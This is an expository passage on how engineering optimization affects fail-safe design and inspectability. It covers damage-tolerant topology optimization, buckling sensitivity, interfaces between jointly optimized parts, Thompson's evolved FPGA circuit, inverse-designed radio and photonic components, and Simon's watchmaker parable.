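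*A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design* (Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby, 2025) found broad agreement among building design guidelines that engineers should analyze sudden damage dynamically, but the optimization tools it reviewed often ignored dynamic effects. *Truss fail-safe optimization* (Whiteside, Dennis and Rigby, 2026) still describes existing methods as relying heavily on static and elastic assumptions. A design that an optimizer labels fail-safe may therefore have been tested only in a simulation that ignores the dynamic effects of a member failing suddenly.

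### When several failure modes coincide

Optimization can also make a structure fragile by bringing several kinds of failure to the same load. For example, a thin-walled tube might be designed to carry as much compression as possible with a fixed amount of metal. The tube can bow sideways along its whole length, or its wall can buckle locally. Because the amount of metal is fixed, a wider tube has a thinner wall. The load that causes bowing is proportional to the square of the radius, while the load that causes local buckling is inversely proportional to it.

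Suppose both loads are 100 kilonewtons at a certain radius. Making the tube 10 percent wider raises the bowing load to 121 but lowers the local buckling load to about 83. Making it 10 percent narrower lowers the bowing load to 81. In theory, the best tube is therefore the one in which both failures occur at the same load.

The two kinds of buckling can make each other worse. A column built from flat plates can often carry more load after its plates start to ripple, and a slender column doesn't lose its strength at once when it begins to bow. But rippled plates are less stiff, so the column bows further, which adds compression to the plates on one side. When both begin at about the same load, the column may collapse suddenly, even though neither kind of buckling alone would cause this.

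The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much small flaws in shape matter in such cases. For one especially sensitive class of structures, his theory gives approximately

P_max ≈ P_c(1 − c√ε)

where P_c is the buckling load of a perfect structure, P_max is the most that the real one can carry, ε is the size of the flaw relative to a dimension such as wall thickness, and c depends on the structure. If c = 1, a flaw of 1 percent of the wall thickness reduces the strength by 10 percent, and a flaw of 4 percent reduces it by 20 percent. Even a flaw too small for most workshops to notice can remove a large part of the margin.

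In *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974), the British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned that designing for simultaneous buckling can make a structure sensitive to small flaws in its shape. The perfect structure that the optimizer analyzes may be the strongest available, but the version a factory can build may be weaker than a less optimized design. An inspector would have to measure the shape very precisely to tell the built structure from the perfect one.

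Failure modes that occur at about the same load raise the overall risk of failure even when they don't affect each other. If a design has ten independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.3 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 3 percent. If only one had that probability and the other nine had generous margins, the chance would stay close to 0.3 percent.

Standard compliance minimization doesn't check for buckling. It may produce slender compression members that look efficient because the calculation assumes they stay straight. Engineers can add buckling constraints and simulate imperfect shapes, but Whiteside and colleagues' review lists buckling among the problems fail-safe optimization still needs to address.

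### Putting the backups back

The most direct remedy is to include damage in the problem. Jansen and colleagues remove the stiffness from a small square patch of the design, calculate the compliance, and repeat this with the patch in other positions. The optimizer then minimizes the compliance in the worst case:

minimize max_j C_j(ρ), subject to Σ v_e ρ_e ≤ V

where C_j is the compliance with patch j missing. Material that is idle in the intact structure now earns its place if it helps in the worst damage case.

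The difficulty is the number of cases, because each position of the patch needs its own structural analysis in every round. Jansen and colleagues had 7,701 positions to analyze for a patch 10 elements wide on a beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other. Zhou and Fleury showed that laying the patches side by side, without overlap, required only 108 positions and produced a similar layout of branches.

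| Beam design (Zhou and Fleury) | Damage cases | Intact compliance | Worst damaged compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 222 | not given |
| Fail-safe, patch width 10 | 108 | 300 | 405 |
| Fail-safe, patch width 22 | 26 | 350 | 644 |

All three designs are allowed the same amount of material. Protection against the smaller patch made the intact beam 35 percent more flexible. For the same problem, Jansen and colleagues' method raised the intact beam's compliance by only about 18 percent, from 202 to 239. Zhou and Fleury attribute much of the difference to partly solid elements in their own designs, which make those designs look more flexible than they are. The true increase is probably closer to 18 percent than to 35.

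Zhou and Fleury also optimized a three-dimensional, car-style control arm, using 327,493 elements and 45 damage cases. The fail-safe version gained a large rib in the middle and was 19 percent more flexible when intact. The worst damage still made it almost four times as flexible, because the material narrows toward two bearings. No arrangement of metal could fix this, so they suggested adding bearings. The optimization was useful here because it showed that the weakness came from the problem statement.

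#### Loopholes in the definition of damage

An optimizer can satisfy a redundancy requirement without providing much protection. If the damage patches sit side by side, a member can run where several of them meet. In three dimensions, each cube of damage may then remove only a quarter of the member's cross-section. Zhou and Fleury expected optimizers to exploit this, although they found that members there usually carry loads less well. Adding a second set of cubes, centered where the first cubes meet, reduces the share of the cross-section that can survive from 75 percent to 50 percent. Guaranteeing that at least one cube completely removes each member requires eight times the original number of cubes and members no wider than half a cube.

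*Adaptive topology optimization of fail-safe truss structures* (Fairclough, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a more serious loophole in the rule that a structure must survive the loss of any one member. An optimizer can replace one bar with 101 thin bars in the same place, which, by the formula for parallel bars, requires only 1 percent more capacity. The structure then passes the test, but a single collision would cut all 101 bars. The paper therefore defines damage by area, so that members close together fail together.

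Optimization can also remove redundancy from joints. In *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure* (2020), an optimizer placed four joints between two parts and had to allow for the failure of any one. Without a minimum distance between joints, it would stack them in pairs, which the paper calls "ideal (but unphysical) redundancy". With a minimum distance, the fail-safe design lost little stiffness when one joint failed. A design optimized without considering failure was stiffer when intact, but a single failure could leave only one joint carrying load.

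In *On stress-constrained fail-safe structural optimization considering partial damage*, Dou and Stolpe found that weakening a bar can be worse for the optimized design than removing it. A weakened bar still carries load and can exceed its stress limit, whereas a missing bar has no stress to check. Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2026), in *Fail-safe optimization concerning partial damage*, showed that this anomaly disappears if the calculation lets the material yield and pass load to other members. The right calculation depends on whether the real material yields or cracks, so an inspector has to know which behavior the calculation was based on.

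Minimizing the worst case also makes many damage cases almost equally severe, much as optimizing the tube brings its two buckling loads together. In Zhou and Fleury's beam with 108 damage cases, 30 were within 2 percent of the worst. This is a sensible use of the material, but it leaves an inspector without a short list of critical places.

#### Cheaper and less direct methods

Robust optimization accounts for uncertain loads, materials or dimensions, but it doesn't test the structure with members missing. It commonly minimizes the average compliance plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the direction of a load varies, the program may add braces for the less common directions, and these can also serve as backup load paths.

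*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) compared a robust design for an L-shaped beam with one that also had to limit the probability of excessive stress. For the second design, the optimizer added bars near the inner corner and the load, and used about 8 percent more material. The probability of failure fell from 1.58 to 0.12 percent in a test with 200,000 random samples. But the comparison doesn't show whether either beam would survive a broken bar, because losing a bar completely is different from a variation in loads.

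Another approach limits how much material the program can put in any small neighborhood, so the design must have many thin branches instead of a few thick ones. This adds little calculation to each round but doesn't test whether the extra branches are in useful places.

In *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks*, Hamann and Kriegesmann (2026) trained a neural network on 12,417 pairs of ordinary and fail-safe designs to avoid the long computation needed to simulate damage. The network converts an ordinary design into a redundant one, and a short optimization then repairs faults such as disconnected branches. The whole process averaged 0.77 hours, compared with 5.13 for the full fail-safe calculation. In the typical test case, worst-case compliance after patch damage was 96 percent lower than for the ordinary design, but 85 percent higher than for the full calculation.

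The network's weakest designs matter more for safety than its typical ones. About 3.6 percent of its designs tolerated patch damage less well than the ordinary designs they were supposed to improve. Hamann and Kriegesmann conclude that the method isn't suitable for safety-critical uses without careful validation. The method would also have to be used 15,563 times to recover the computing time spent on training and data.

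Their tests found a problem with the full calculation too. When they removed whole branches or junctions instead of square patches, 5 percent of the calculation's fail-safe designs performed worse than the ordinary ones. Some of the damage was closer to the load than the optimization had allowed for. In other cases, the broken branch lay between patches, so no single patch had removed it completely. A certificate that a structure is fail-safe is therefore of little use unless it describes the damage it covers.

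An inspector also can't rely on a design's appearance. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) describes a neural network that generates optimized shapes directly, and some of its failed designs look very similar to good ones. The paper counts a design as failed if its compliance is more than double that of a conventional optimizer's design. By that measure, 39 percent of the network's designs failed, and 5 to 10 rounds of ordinary optimization reduced this to 16 percent. A small gap in one branch can ruin a structure, and a network that has learned the general look of good designs can still leave such gaps.

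### Inspecting the physical part

Aerospace engineers assume that parts will crack, corrode or suffer accidental damage. Damage tolerance is a structure's ability to remain safe until someone finds and repairs the damage. US rules for large airplanes require manufacturers to evaluate damage tolerance and set inspections based on the results. Manufacturers can meet the requirement by using redundant load paths or by showing that a crack would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it before the part breaks.

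The handbook that Zhou and Fleury quote requires engineers to specify how and how often to inspect a fail-safe structure. The size of the damage that the structure has to survive depends on how far a crack could grow between inspections. The patch width in fail-safe optimization corresponds to this damage size. If inspectors can find only large cracks, the designer has to use a larger patch, which makes the optimized structure less stiff after damage. In Zhou and Fleury's beam, increasing the patch width from 10 to 22 raised the compliance in the worst damage case from 405 to 644.

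Suppose a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from the smallest size that inspectors can detect to the size that breaks the part. An inspection every 2,000 flights gives at least two chances to catch it. If each inspection independently has a 90 percent chance of finding the crack, two inspections will both miss it in 1 percent of cases. If an awkward shape lowers the detection rate to 70 percent, that figure rises to 9 percent.

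Topology-optimized parts are often awkward to inspect because they have curved surfaces, varying thickness and tight corners where branches meet. Non-destructive tests, which look for flaws without harming the part, work well on simpler shapes such as flat plates and straight tubes. Penetrant dye reveals only cracks that reach an accessible surface. Eddy-current probes, which detect how a flaw disturbs small electric currents in metal, have to follow the surface closely. With ultrasound, an inspector must distinguish the echo of a flaw from the echo of the far wall.

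3D printing makes many of these shapes practical to make, but it can leave pores or poorly fused layers inside the metal. Its rough surfaces also trap inspection dye and can hide small cracks. X-ray computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays, works on almost any outer shape, but its resolution usually falls as parts get larger. If a scanner divides a part 200 millimeters wide into 2,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.1 millimeters. If a flaw must span three pixels to be visible, it has to be at least 0.3 millimeters across. For a part one meter wide, that minimum rises to 1.5 millimeters. Closed cracks can be narrower than either limit, and an airline can't easily put an installed part in a scanner.

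An optimized part may also have fewer obvious places to check for cracks. In the bolted bracket, an experienced inspector would start with the holes and sharp corners, where stress concentrates. An optimizer that limits the highest stress will smooth out these concentrations, which makes a crack less likely but its location harder to predict.

At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineer Ryan McClelland has used generative design software, which typically includes topology optimization, to produce mounts and brackets for spacecraft and scientific instruments. Engineers analyze each generated shape before it is made. McClelland has said that these parts have much lower stress concentrations than human designs, but that the software sometimes makes members too thin if nobody intervenes. Workshops can mill many of the parts from solid metal, which avoids the internal flaws of 3D printing.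 Nobody can routinely inspect a bracket once it is in space, so success there is weak evidence about parts that need regular checks for decades.

Designers can include inspection in the optimization by setting a minimum thickness, keeping space open for a probe, or requiring flat surfaces where ultrasonic tests are needed. *Extremal Structures with Embedded Pre-Failure Indicators* (2024) goes further and adds features that give warning before an optimized structure fails. Someone who knows how the part will be maintained has to supply such requirements. Yu and colleagues' system, for example, doesn't yet produce schedules for non-destructive examination.

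Merging several parts into one can make inspection easier. A bolted or riveted assembly has overlapping surfaces where corrosion can spread out of sight, and fatigue cracks often start at its fastener holes. A single piece has no such overlaps or holes, so if its surfaces are smooth and easy to reach, it may need less inspection than the assembly it replaces.

But joints also divide a structure into pieces that can fail separately. A crack in one riveted strip usually stops at the strip's edge, while a crack in a single piece can keep growing into the neighboring branches. Under the handbook's definition, a one-piece structure is therefore fail-safe only if it can survive partial failure, meaning the loss of a chunk of material. A merged part can meet that requirement if it has enough branches and someone has tested the loss of each one. But it is harder to repair than a riveted structure,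 since a mechanic can replace a cracked strip but may have to scrap the whole merged part.

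## How optimizing across boundaries removes interfaces

Merging several metal parts into one removes the joints between them. An optimizer that adjusts two parts at once, without holding either to a fixed limit, can also remove the interface between them even though the parts stay separate. An inspector may then need to know the details of one part to approve the other.

### Why a fixed interface has a cost

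To an optimizer, an interface is a constraint. Let F be the set of designs that meet the requirements, and let I be the designs in F that also respect a given interface. Every design in I is also in F, so

min f(x) over I ≥ min f(x) over F

where f is the cost to minimize. The interface can leave the lowest possible cost unchanged or raise it, but can't reduce it.

Suppose a machine must place a component within 10 micrometers of its target. Its arm adds an error of up to *a* micrometers and its camera an error of up to *b*, so *a* + *b* can be at most 10. In thousands of dollars, the arm costs 100/*a* and the camera costs 400/*b*. If the arm team and the camera team agree in advance to split the allowed error equally, each part gets 5 micrometers. The arm then costs $20,000 and the camera $80,000, for a total of $100,000.

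At that split, loosening the camera's limit saves 16 per micrometer, while tightening the arm's limit adds only 4. An optimizer that controls both parts therefore shifts the budget toward the camera until the two rates are equal:

100/a² = 400/b², so b = 2a

This gives the arm 3.33 micrometers and the camera 6.67. The arm now costs 30 and the camera 60, for a total of 90.

Then the arm's supplier goes out of business, and the replacement costs 400/a. The best split is now 5/5 again.

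| Design | Arm limit | Camera limit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface, original arm | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Joint optimum, original arm | 3.33 | 6.67 | 90 |
| Fixed interface, new arm | 5 | 5 | 160 |
| Joint design, new arm, same camera | 3.33 | 6.67 | 180 |
| Joint design, new arm, redesigned camera | 5 | 5 | 160 |

With the fixed interface, the camera team doesn't have to change anything, and any earlier inspection of the camera is still valid. In the jointly optimized machine, someone must either redesign and reinspect the camera or accept a total cost of 180.

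Joint optimization can still be the better choice. If redesigning the camera would cost more than the 20 it saves, the joint design costs 90 without a change of supplier and 180 with one, while the fixed interface costs 100 and 160. The joint design is then cheaper on average if the chance of a change is below one in three. But the optimizer doesn't make this comparison, because its objective, 100/a + 400/b, doesn't include the chance of a change or the cost of another inspection.

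The teams could also write down 3.33 and 6.67 as the new limits. They would save the 10, and an inspector could check each part against its own limit. But the limits would be less stable, since the camera's limit now depends on the price of the arm. The interface disappears completely only if nobody records the limits, or if the design no longer has separate parts to assign them to.

The inequality describes the best possible design, which a real search may never find. An interface can help by dividing a problem into pieces small enough to solve. Brown, Santamaria-Botello and Aaen (2025) break large microwave networks into a grid of simpler connected blocks because designing the whole structure at once becomes infeasible as it grows.

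### Problems that divide cleanly and problems that don't

Whether a fixed interface worsens a design's performance depends on how the parts affect the objective. *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (Dorigo, Vischia et al., 2026) analyzes this for systems such as particle detectors, where engineers have traditionally finished the hardware before tuning the software that analyzes its data. The paper writes the objective as f(h, s), where h describes the hardware and s the software.

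A problem is block-separable if

f(h, s) = Ψ(A(h) + B(s))

where Ψ is an increasing function. The hardware team can minimize A and the software team can minimize B without talking to each other, and together they will reach the best overall design. A boundary between the two then costs nothing. A simple objective that doesn't divide this way is

f(h, s) = A(h) + B(s) + hᵀMs

The last term makes the best hardware depend on the software. If M is zero, the term vanishes. The larger M is, the more the teams may lose by working separately.

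In the arm-and-camera example, the objective is separable because the costs add up. The difficulty comes from the shared budget, which Dorigo and colleagues list as one common source of coupling. If the teams start at 5/5 and take turns improving their own parts, they never leave that split. The arm can't use more than 5 micrometers while the camera holds the other 5, and tightening the arm only makes it more expensive. The same is true for the camera, so somebody has to change both limits at once to reach a different split.

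Dorigo and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the result of joint optimization by the average result of designing the parts in sequence. For teams that start at 5/5, the ratio is 90/100, or 0.9. They also describe a study in which optimizing a four-legged robot's body and controller together cut its energy use at a trot by up to 17.4 percent.

A better interface can sometimes remove the coupling. Dorigo and colleagues give the example of a proposed detector made of layers of gas-filled tubes, each five meters long, which register passing particles. Software reconstructs the particles' paths. If it receives only a list of which tubes gave a signal, engineers have to retune it whenever they move the tubes. If each signal comes with the tube's position and radius, the same software works for any arrangement. The hardware team can then move the tubes freely, but more information has to pass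 across the boundary. Dorigo and colleagues caution that such a reformulation isn't always feasible or useful.

They also argue that AI makes joint optimization practical where older methods took too long, mainly by replacing slow simulations with surrogates. This could remove boundaries that engineers keep only because they can't optimize everything at once. For example, the startup Ricursive Intelligence claims to optimize a computer chip as a whole instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

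### A circuit that ignored the boundaries between its cells

The best-known example of a search that ignored interfaces produced an electronic circuit in the 1990s. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs and produces new ones by combining and randomly altering the better ones. He ran it on a Xilinx XC6216 field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Configuring that corner took 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² settings.

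The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task is easy with a clock or external timing components, but the circuit had neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle.

Thompson loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. He ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at about five seconds per test. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100.

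The final circuit had many feedback loops and no modular structure. Thompson found this unsurprising because nothing in the encoding favored modules. The score didn't penalize modules, but it didn't steer the search toward them either, so the search was unlikely to find any among so many possible settings. This fits Simon's point that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems.

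The search also broke a more basic interface, digital designers' assumption that each logic cell outputs a 0 or a 1 and affects other cells only through wires. Physically, a cell is a group of transistors that can amplify and produce voltages in between. The intermediate circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem absurd to a digital designer, and he concluded that the evolved circuit was using the cells as analog components.

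#### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held the output of one cell at a time at a constant value. If the score didn't fall, he left that cell fixed and tried another. The circuit still worked with only 32 cells left unfixed.

Some cells also mattered even though no connected path led from them to the output. When Thompson held the output of one of these cells constant, the circuit performed much worse, although no neighboring cell used that output. He suggested that such cells might influence others through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which. The wiring diagram couldn't reveal these interactions, although it was accurate and complete.

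Fixing certain cells reduced the score by too little for the automatic test to detect, but once the program had fixed all of them, the combined effect was obvious. Thompson had to repeat these tests by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. An inspector who removes one part at a time and sees no change could likewise conclude, wrongly, that none of the parts matter.

#### Temperature and location

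During the experiment, the chip's temperature varied over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius around 31, and the final circuit worked perfectly within that range. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and at 43 degrees the output for the 10-kilohertz tone began to drop briefly to zero. When he cooled the chip to 23.5 degrees by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1-kilohertz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit measured time by the natural behavior of its components, which changes with temperature.

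The circuit gave a steady output at every tested frequency above 4.5 kilohertz or below 1.6 kilohertz, although its score depended only on the two test tones. Optimization had left a wide margin in frequency and a much smaller one in temperature, without the objective requiring either.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, but another circuit in the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population was working perfectly again. The original circuit therefore depended partly on small physical differences between nominally identical patches of silicon.

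He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding only circuits that worked on all of them. This would turn the unwritten operating conditions into constraints. He said success wasn't certain, since no test could cover every combination of conditions. The same problem affects newer work. According to *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* (2026), most AI methods for high-frequency circuits still either target a single design point or need compute-intensive simulations of many operating conditions. The paper proposes learned models of how manufacturing, voltage and temperature affect the circuit.

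Thompson argued that human engineers have to avoid such circuits. To make design tractable, they divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at each level. He thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, but admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

Thompson's results don't carry over directly to most design software, which evaluates designs in simulation. He scored circuits on a physical chip, so the search could use any effect the chip had. A search that runs in simulation can't build a design around an interaction the simulator leaves out. Such an interaction may still spoil the finished product, but usually by making it perform worse than predicted, which a measurement can reveal.

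### Radio circuits without familiar parts

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Besides transistors, they contain passive metal structures that combine signals or pass power efficiently from one stage to the next. An engineer normally starts from a standard arrangement of inductors, transformers and transmission lines, then adjusts their dimensions. Each component has a known purpose, so another engineer can tell from the layout roughly what the structure is meant to do.

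Inverse design starts from the behavior instead. For a passive structure, the user can state this as scattering parameters, or S-parameters, which describe what happens to a wave that enters at one port, or connection point. For a structure with two ports, they form a 2 × 2 matrix at each frequency:

S = [S₁₁ S₁₂; S₂₁ S₂₂]

S₂₁ is the wave leaving port 2 divided by the wave entering port 1, and S₁₁ is the part that reflects back out of port 1. The fraction of power that passes through is |S₂₁|². The optimizer searches for a metal pattern whose S-matrix matches the target, and the pattern doesn't need to contain a recognizable inductor.

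Calculating the matrix from the pattern is slow, so many methods train a neural network as a surrogate. In *Alpha-RF* (2026), which designs filters, the network takes less than 100 milliseconds per layout, compared with four minutes for a full electromagnetic simulation, so a search can try at least 2,400 layouts in the time one simulation takes. Some newer systems generate the pattern directly. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, a type of neural network better known for generating images, which takes the desired S-parameters as input.

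Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has applied inverse design to complete amplifiers. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes designing the metal structures together with the circuits around them. The group's later *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices score well. The program chooses the circuit's arrangement and component values, and inverse design then produces the metal that connects the components. The paper demonstrates amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

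In an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), Sengupta said one amplifier's layout looked "more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than the usual symmetrical structures. The diffusion model takes about six minutes to produce a fabrication-ready structure. The prototypes reportedly beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, although this is the developers' own comparison. *K-TRAIL* (2026), which also deals with radio-circuit design, cites one of the group's amplifiers, whose maximum output power stays within 3 decibels of its peak (at least half the peak power) from 30 to 94 gigahertz.

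Human templates are constraints too, so removing them can only improve the best available score. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, says there is "no reason to believe that this approach is optimal in any sense", referring to the traditional approach. That is a fair point about performance, but a template also lets the next engineer see what a piece of metal is for, which S-parameters don't measure.

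Electronics For You describes a framework that lets engineers choose how much interpretability to trade for performance, with one mode producing highly unconventional layouts. The framework is probably the Princeton group's work, since *K-TRAIL* also cites a 2026 paper by Sengupta on low-noise amplifiers whose title refers to a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If the group publishes the performance of both styles for the same specification, the difference will directly show how much performance is lost by keeping a layout readable.

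### Photonic components and the limits of manufacturing

Photonic chips guide light through narrow channels called waveguides. In *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to design three components for these chips: a splitter that separates two frequencies of light, a sorter that separates two spatial patterns of light, and a mirror. The algorithm is a numerical optimizer that follows gradients, much like the one in topology optimization, though Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* calls it AI. Live Science reports that the components are up to 500 times smaller than earlier ones.

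The user marks out a small area and specifies which light enters and where it should leave, and the program computes where in that area to put silicon nitride. Each round simulates light instead of forces. The mirror took 200 rounds, and the first version of the mode sorter took about as many.

The table gives the measured results. Loss is the light that disappears on the way through, and crosstalk is light that ends up in the wrong output. Both are in decibels, where −3 means about half the power and −10 means a tenth.

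| Component | Size (micrometers) | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter, frequencies far apart | 5 × 5 | loss about −1.9 dB; crosstalk −7 dB in one channel, −3 dB in the other |
| Splitter, frequencies close together | 8 × 8 | loss about −1.5 dB; crosstalk −11 dB at best |
| Mode sorter, small | 8 × 8 | loss about −2 dB; crosstalk −18 dB at best |
| Mode sorter, large | 15 × 10 | loss about −2 dB; crosstalk −17 dB at best |
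| Mirror | 11 × 2.8 | reflects up to 98.5 percent |

The smallest splitter performed worse than its simulation, which had predicted crosstalk of −8 decibels in both channels. Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to sloping side walls and to gaps left partly unfilled in manufacturing, both of which the simulation left out.

To keep the components manufacturable, the program allowed no feature smaller than 80 to 100 nanometers, limited how sharply edges could curve, and filtered the pattern in every round. Bi and colleagues checked the result with a separate three-dimensional simulation and removed by hand any remaining small features that were likely to be fabricated incorrectly. None of these constraints required that a person be able to understand the pattern.

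The large mode sorter shows how extra space can make performance more consistent across frequencies. The small sorter is slightly better at its best frequency, but its crosstalk varies by 15 decibels across the tested range, while the large one's varies by only 1 decibel. An engineer can therefore describe the large sorter's crosstalk with a single number and be nearly right at every frequency in that range. The two versions also differed in material thickness, so the extra area may not explain all of the improvement.

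Bi said in a statement quoted by Live Science that the optimization finds a structure that does the job, "often one no human would have drawn". Simulations show how light moves through the patterns. In the splitter, for instance, each frequency takes its own path to its own output. The designers can therefore follow the light through the component, but that is different from knowing why a particular hole is there or what would happen without it.

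### Unreadable parts with clean interfaces

The photonic mirror suggests that optimization can produce these shapes without destroying the modules. Bi and colleagues placed two of the mirrors at the ends of waveguides of two different lengths, so that light bounced between them. Both versions worked, with the same peak performance. The researchers also connected two mode sorters back to back, and the pair behaved much as the simulation predicted. A designer could use either component knowing only what it does at its ports. Parnas wanted the same for software modules, whose users should not need to know what is inside.

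S-parameters provide the same kind of interface for passive radio structures. *Alpha-RF* notes that the S-parameter matrix fully describes the frequency response of a passive two-port filter. An engineer can measure the matrix and calculate how the filter will behave in a larger circuit without understanding the metal pattern. An inspector can also compare the matrix with the specification. Evidence for whole systems is still limited, because the photonic team hasn't yet combined its different components into a complete circuit.

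The description at the ports also has to cover everything that affects the circuit's behavior. S-parameters are valid only if doubling the input doubles the output, which is no longer true of an amplifier near its maximum power, and only at the temperatures and frequencies that someone measured or simulated. They also require signals to enter and leave only through the ports, but on a crowded chip, a structure can affect its neighbors through the space or silicon between them. Thompson's circuit had one input and one output, and a specification of its behavior at those two points would have looked complete but omitted the temperature and the circuit's location on the chip.

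The reverse can also happen, with parts that are easy to understand but no longer independent. Imagine an amplifier with two stages that needs a total gain of 20 decibels at both 60 and 80 gigahertz:

| Design | Stage | Gain at 60 GHz | Gain at 80 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface | First | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed interface | Second | 10 | 10 |
| Joint optimization | First | 13 | 7 |
| Joint optimization | Second | 7 | 13 |

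Both designs meet the specification. Each stage of the joint design might be a textbook circuit that any radio engineer can read. But if someone replaces the first stage with a standard one that has a gain of 10 at both frequencies, the total becomes 17 at one and 23 at the other, because the second stage is right only in combination with the original first stage. Human engineers also use this technique, called stagger tuning, and normally document it so that nobody treats the stages as interchangeable. An optimizer that controls both stages could produce the same dependence without anyone choosing or documenting it.

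Losing an interface is often worse for an inspector than losing the ability to read a component. If an unreadable component has a reliable interface, the difficulty stays inside that component, and a good set of measurements can cover most of the behavior the rest of the system depends on. Without the interface, the inspector has to consider the parts together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

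Even so, an inspector can't tell from a clean interface how a component will fail. Conventional mirrors on photonic chips use regular patterns, such as rows of holes. An engineer can use the spacing to estimate which wavelengths a mirror reflects and how a spacing error would shift them. For a free-form mirror, the engineer has to simulate each possible defect separately.

A designer can keep a free-form shape partly understandable by constraining the optimizer's search. *Inverse design of multiresonance filters via quasi-normal mode theory* (2025) uses known mathematical rules for filters to set the required resonances (the frequencies at which a structure naturally responds most strongly). The optimizer can choose any shape that has these resonances. An engineer still can't say what each piece of the shape does, but knows which resonances produce the filter's response and can check whether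 a damaged or badly made copy still has them.

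## When optimization produces modules

Thompson's search did not favor modular circuits, because modularity did not affect the score. Other searches have produced modules without anyone asking for them, under particular conditions such as goals that changed during the search or a penalty for each connection.

### The two watchmakers

Simon's parable compares two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of them into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but when he answers the phone, he loses only the one he is working on.

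If each added part carries a 1 percent chance of interruption, Tempus will finish a watch about once in 23,000 attempts, because he must add 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption. Hora will finish a ten-part assembly about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

A list of study questions from MIT credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that this calculation is wrong, though only by a factor of two. Simon charged Hora five parts per attempt, which is roughly his loss when a call interrupts him, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts. If p is the chance of interruption, the average number of parts a watchmaker must add to complete an assembly of n parts is

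((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

Hora's advantage therefore depends on frequent interruptions that destroy unfinished work. With fewer than about one interruption per 5,000 parts, Tempus is slightly faster, because he doesn't spend time joining subassemblies. The parable also assumes that a finished subassembly never falls apart. Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously for biological evolution, although he thought his assumptions understated the benefit of subassemblies. He concluded that complex things evolve quickly only if there are enough stable intermediate forms.

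A computer search rarely loses unfinished work, because it can save its best design and return to it after a bad change. It still needs intermediate designs that score well enough to keep, but these don't have to be modular. Thompson gave credit for partial success, so his search could improve one tangled circuit step by step.

### Goals that change during the search

The essay *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts the products of genetic algorithms, which it calls "a mess", with living things. Biologists can fuse part of one protein to another protein, for example, and the part keeps its function. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) suggested that the difference comes from how goals change.

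"Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs" (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) describes experiments that evolved logic circuits and small neural networks, either with a fixed goal or with changing goals that shared the same sub-problems. For example, a circuit might first have to compute (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Later, the AND becomes an OR. A circuit with a separate module for each XOR needs a change only where it combines their results, while a tangled circuit may need changes throughout. If the goal keeps switching, circuits that adapt quickly will tend to take over the population.

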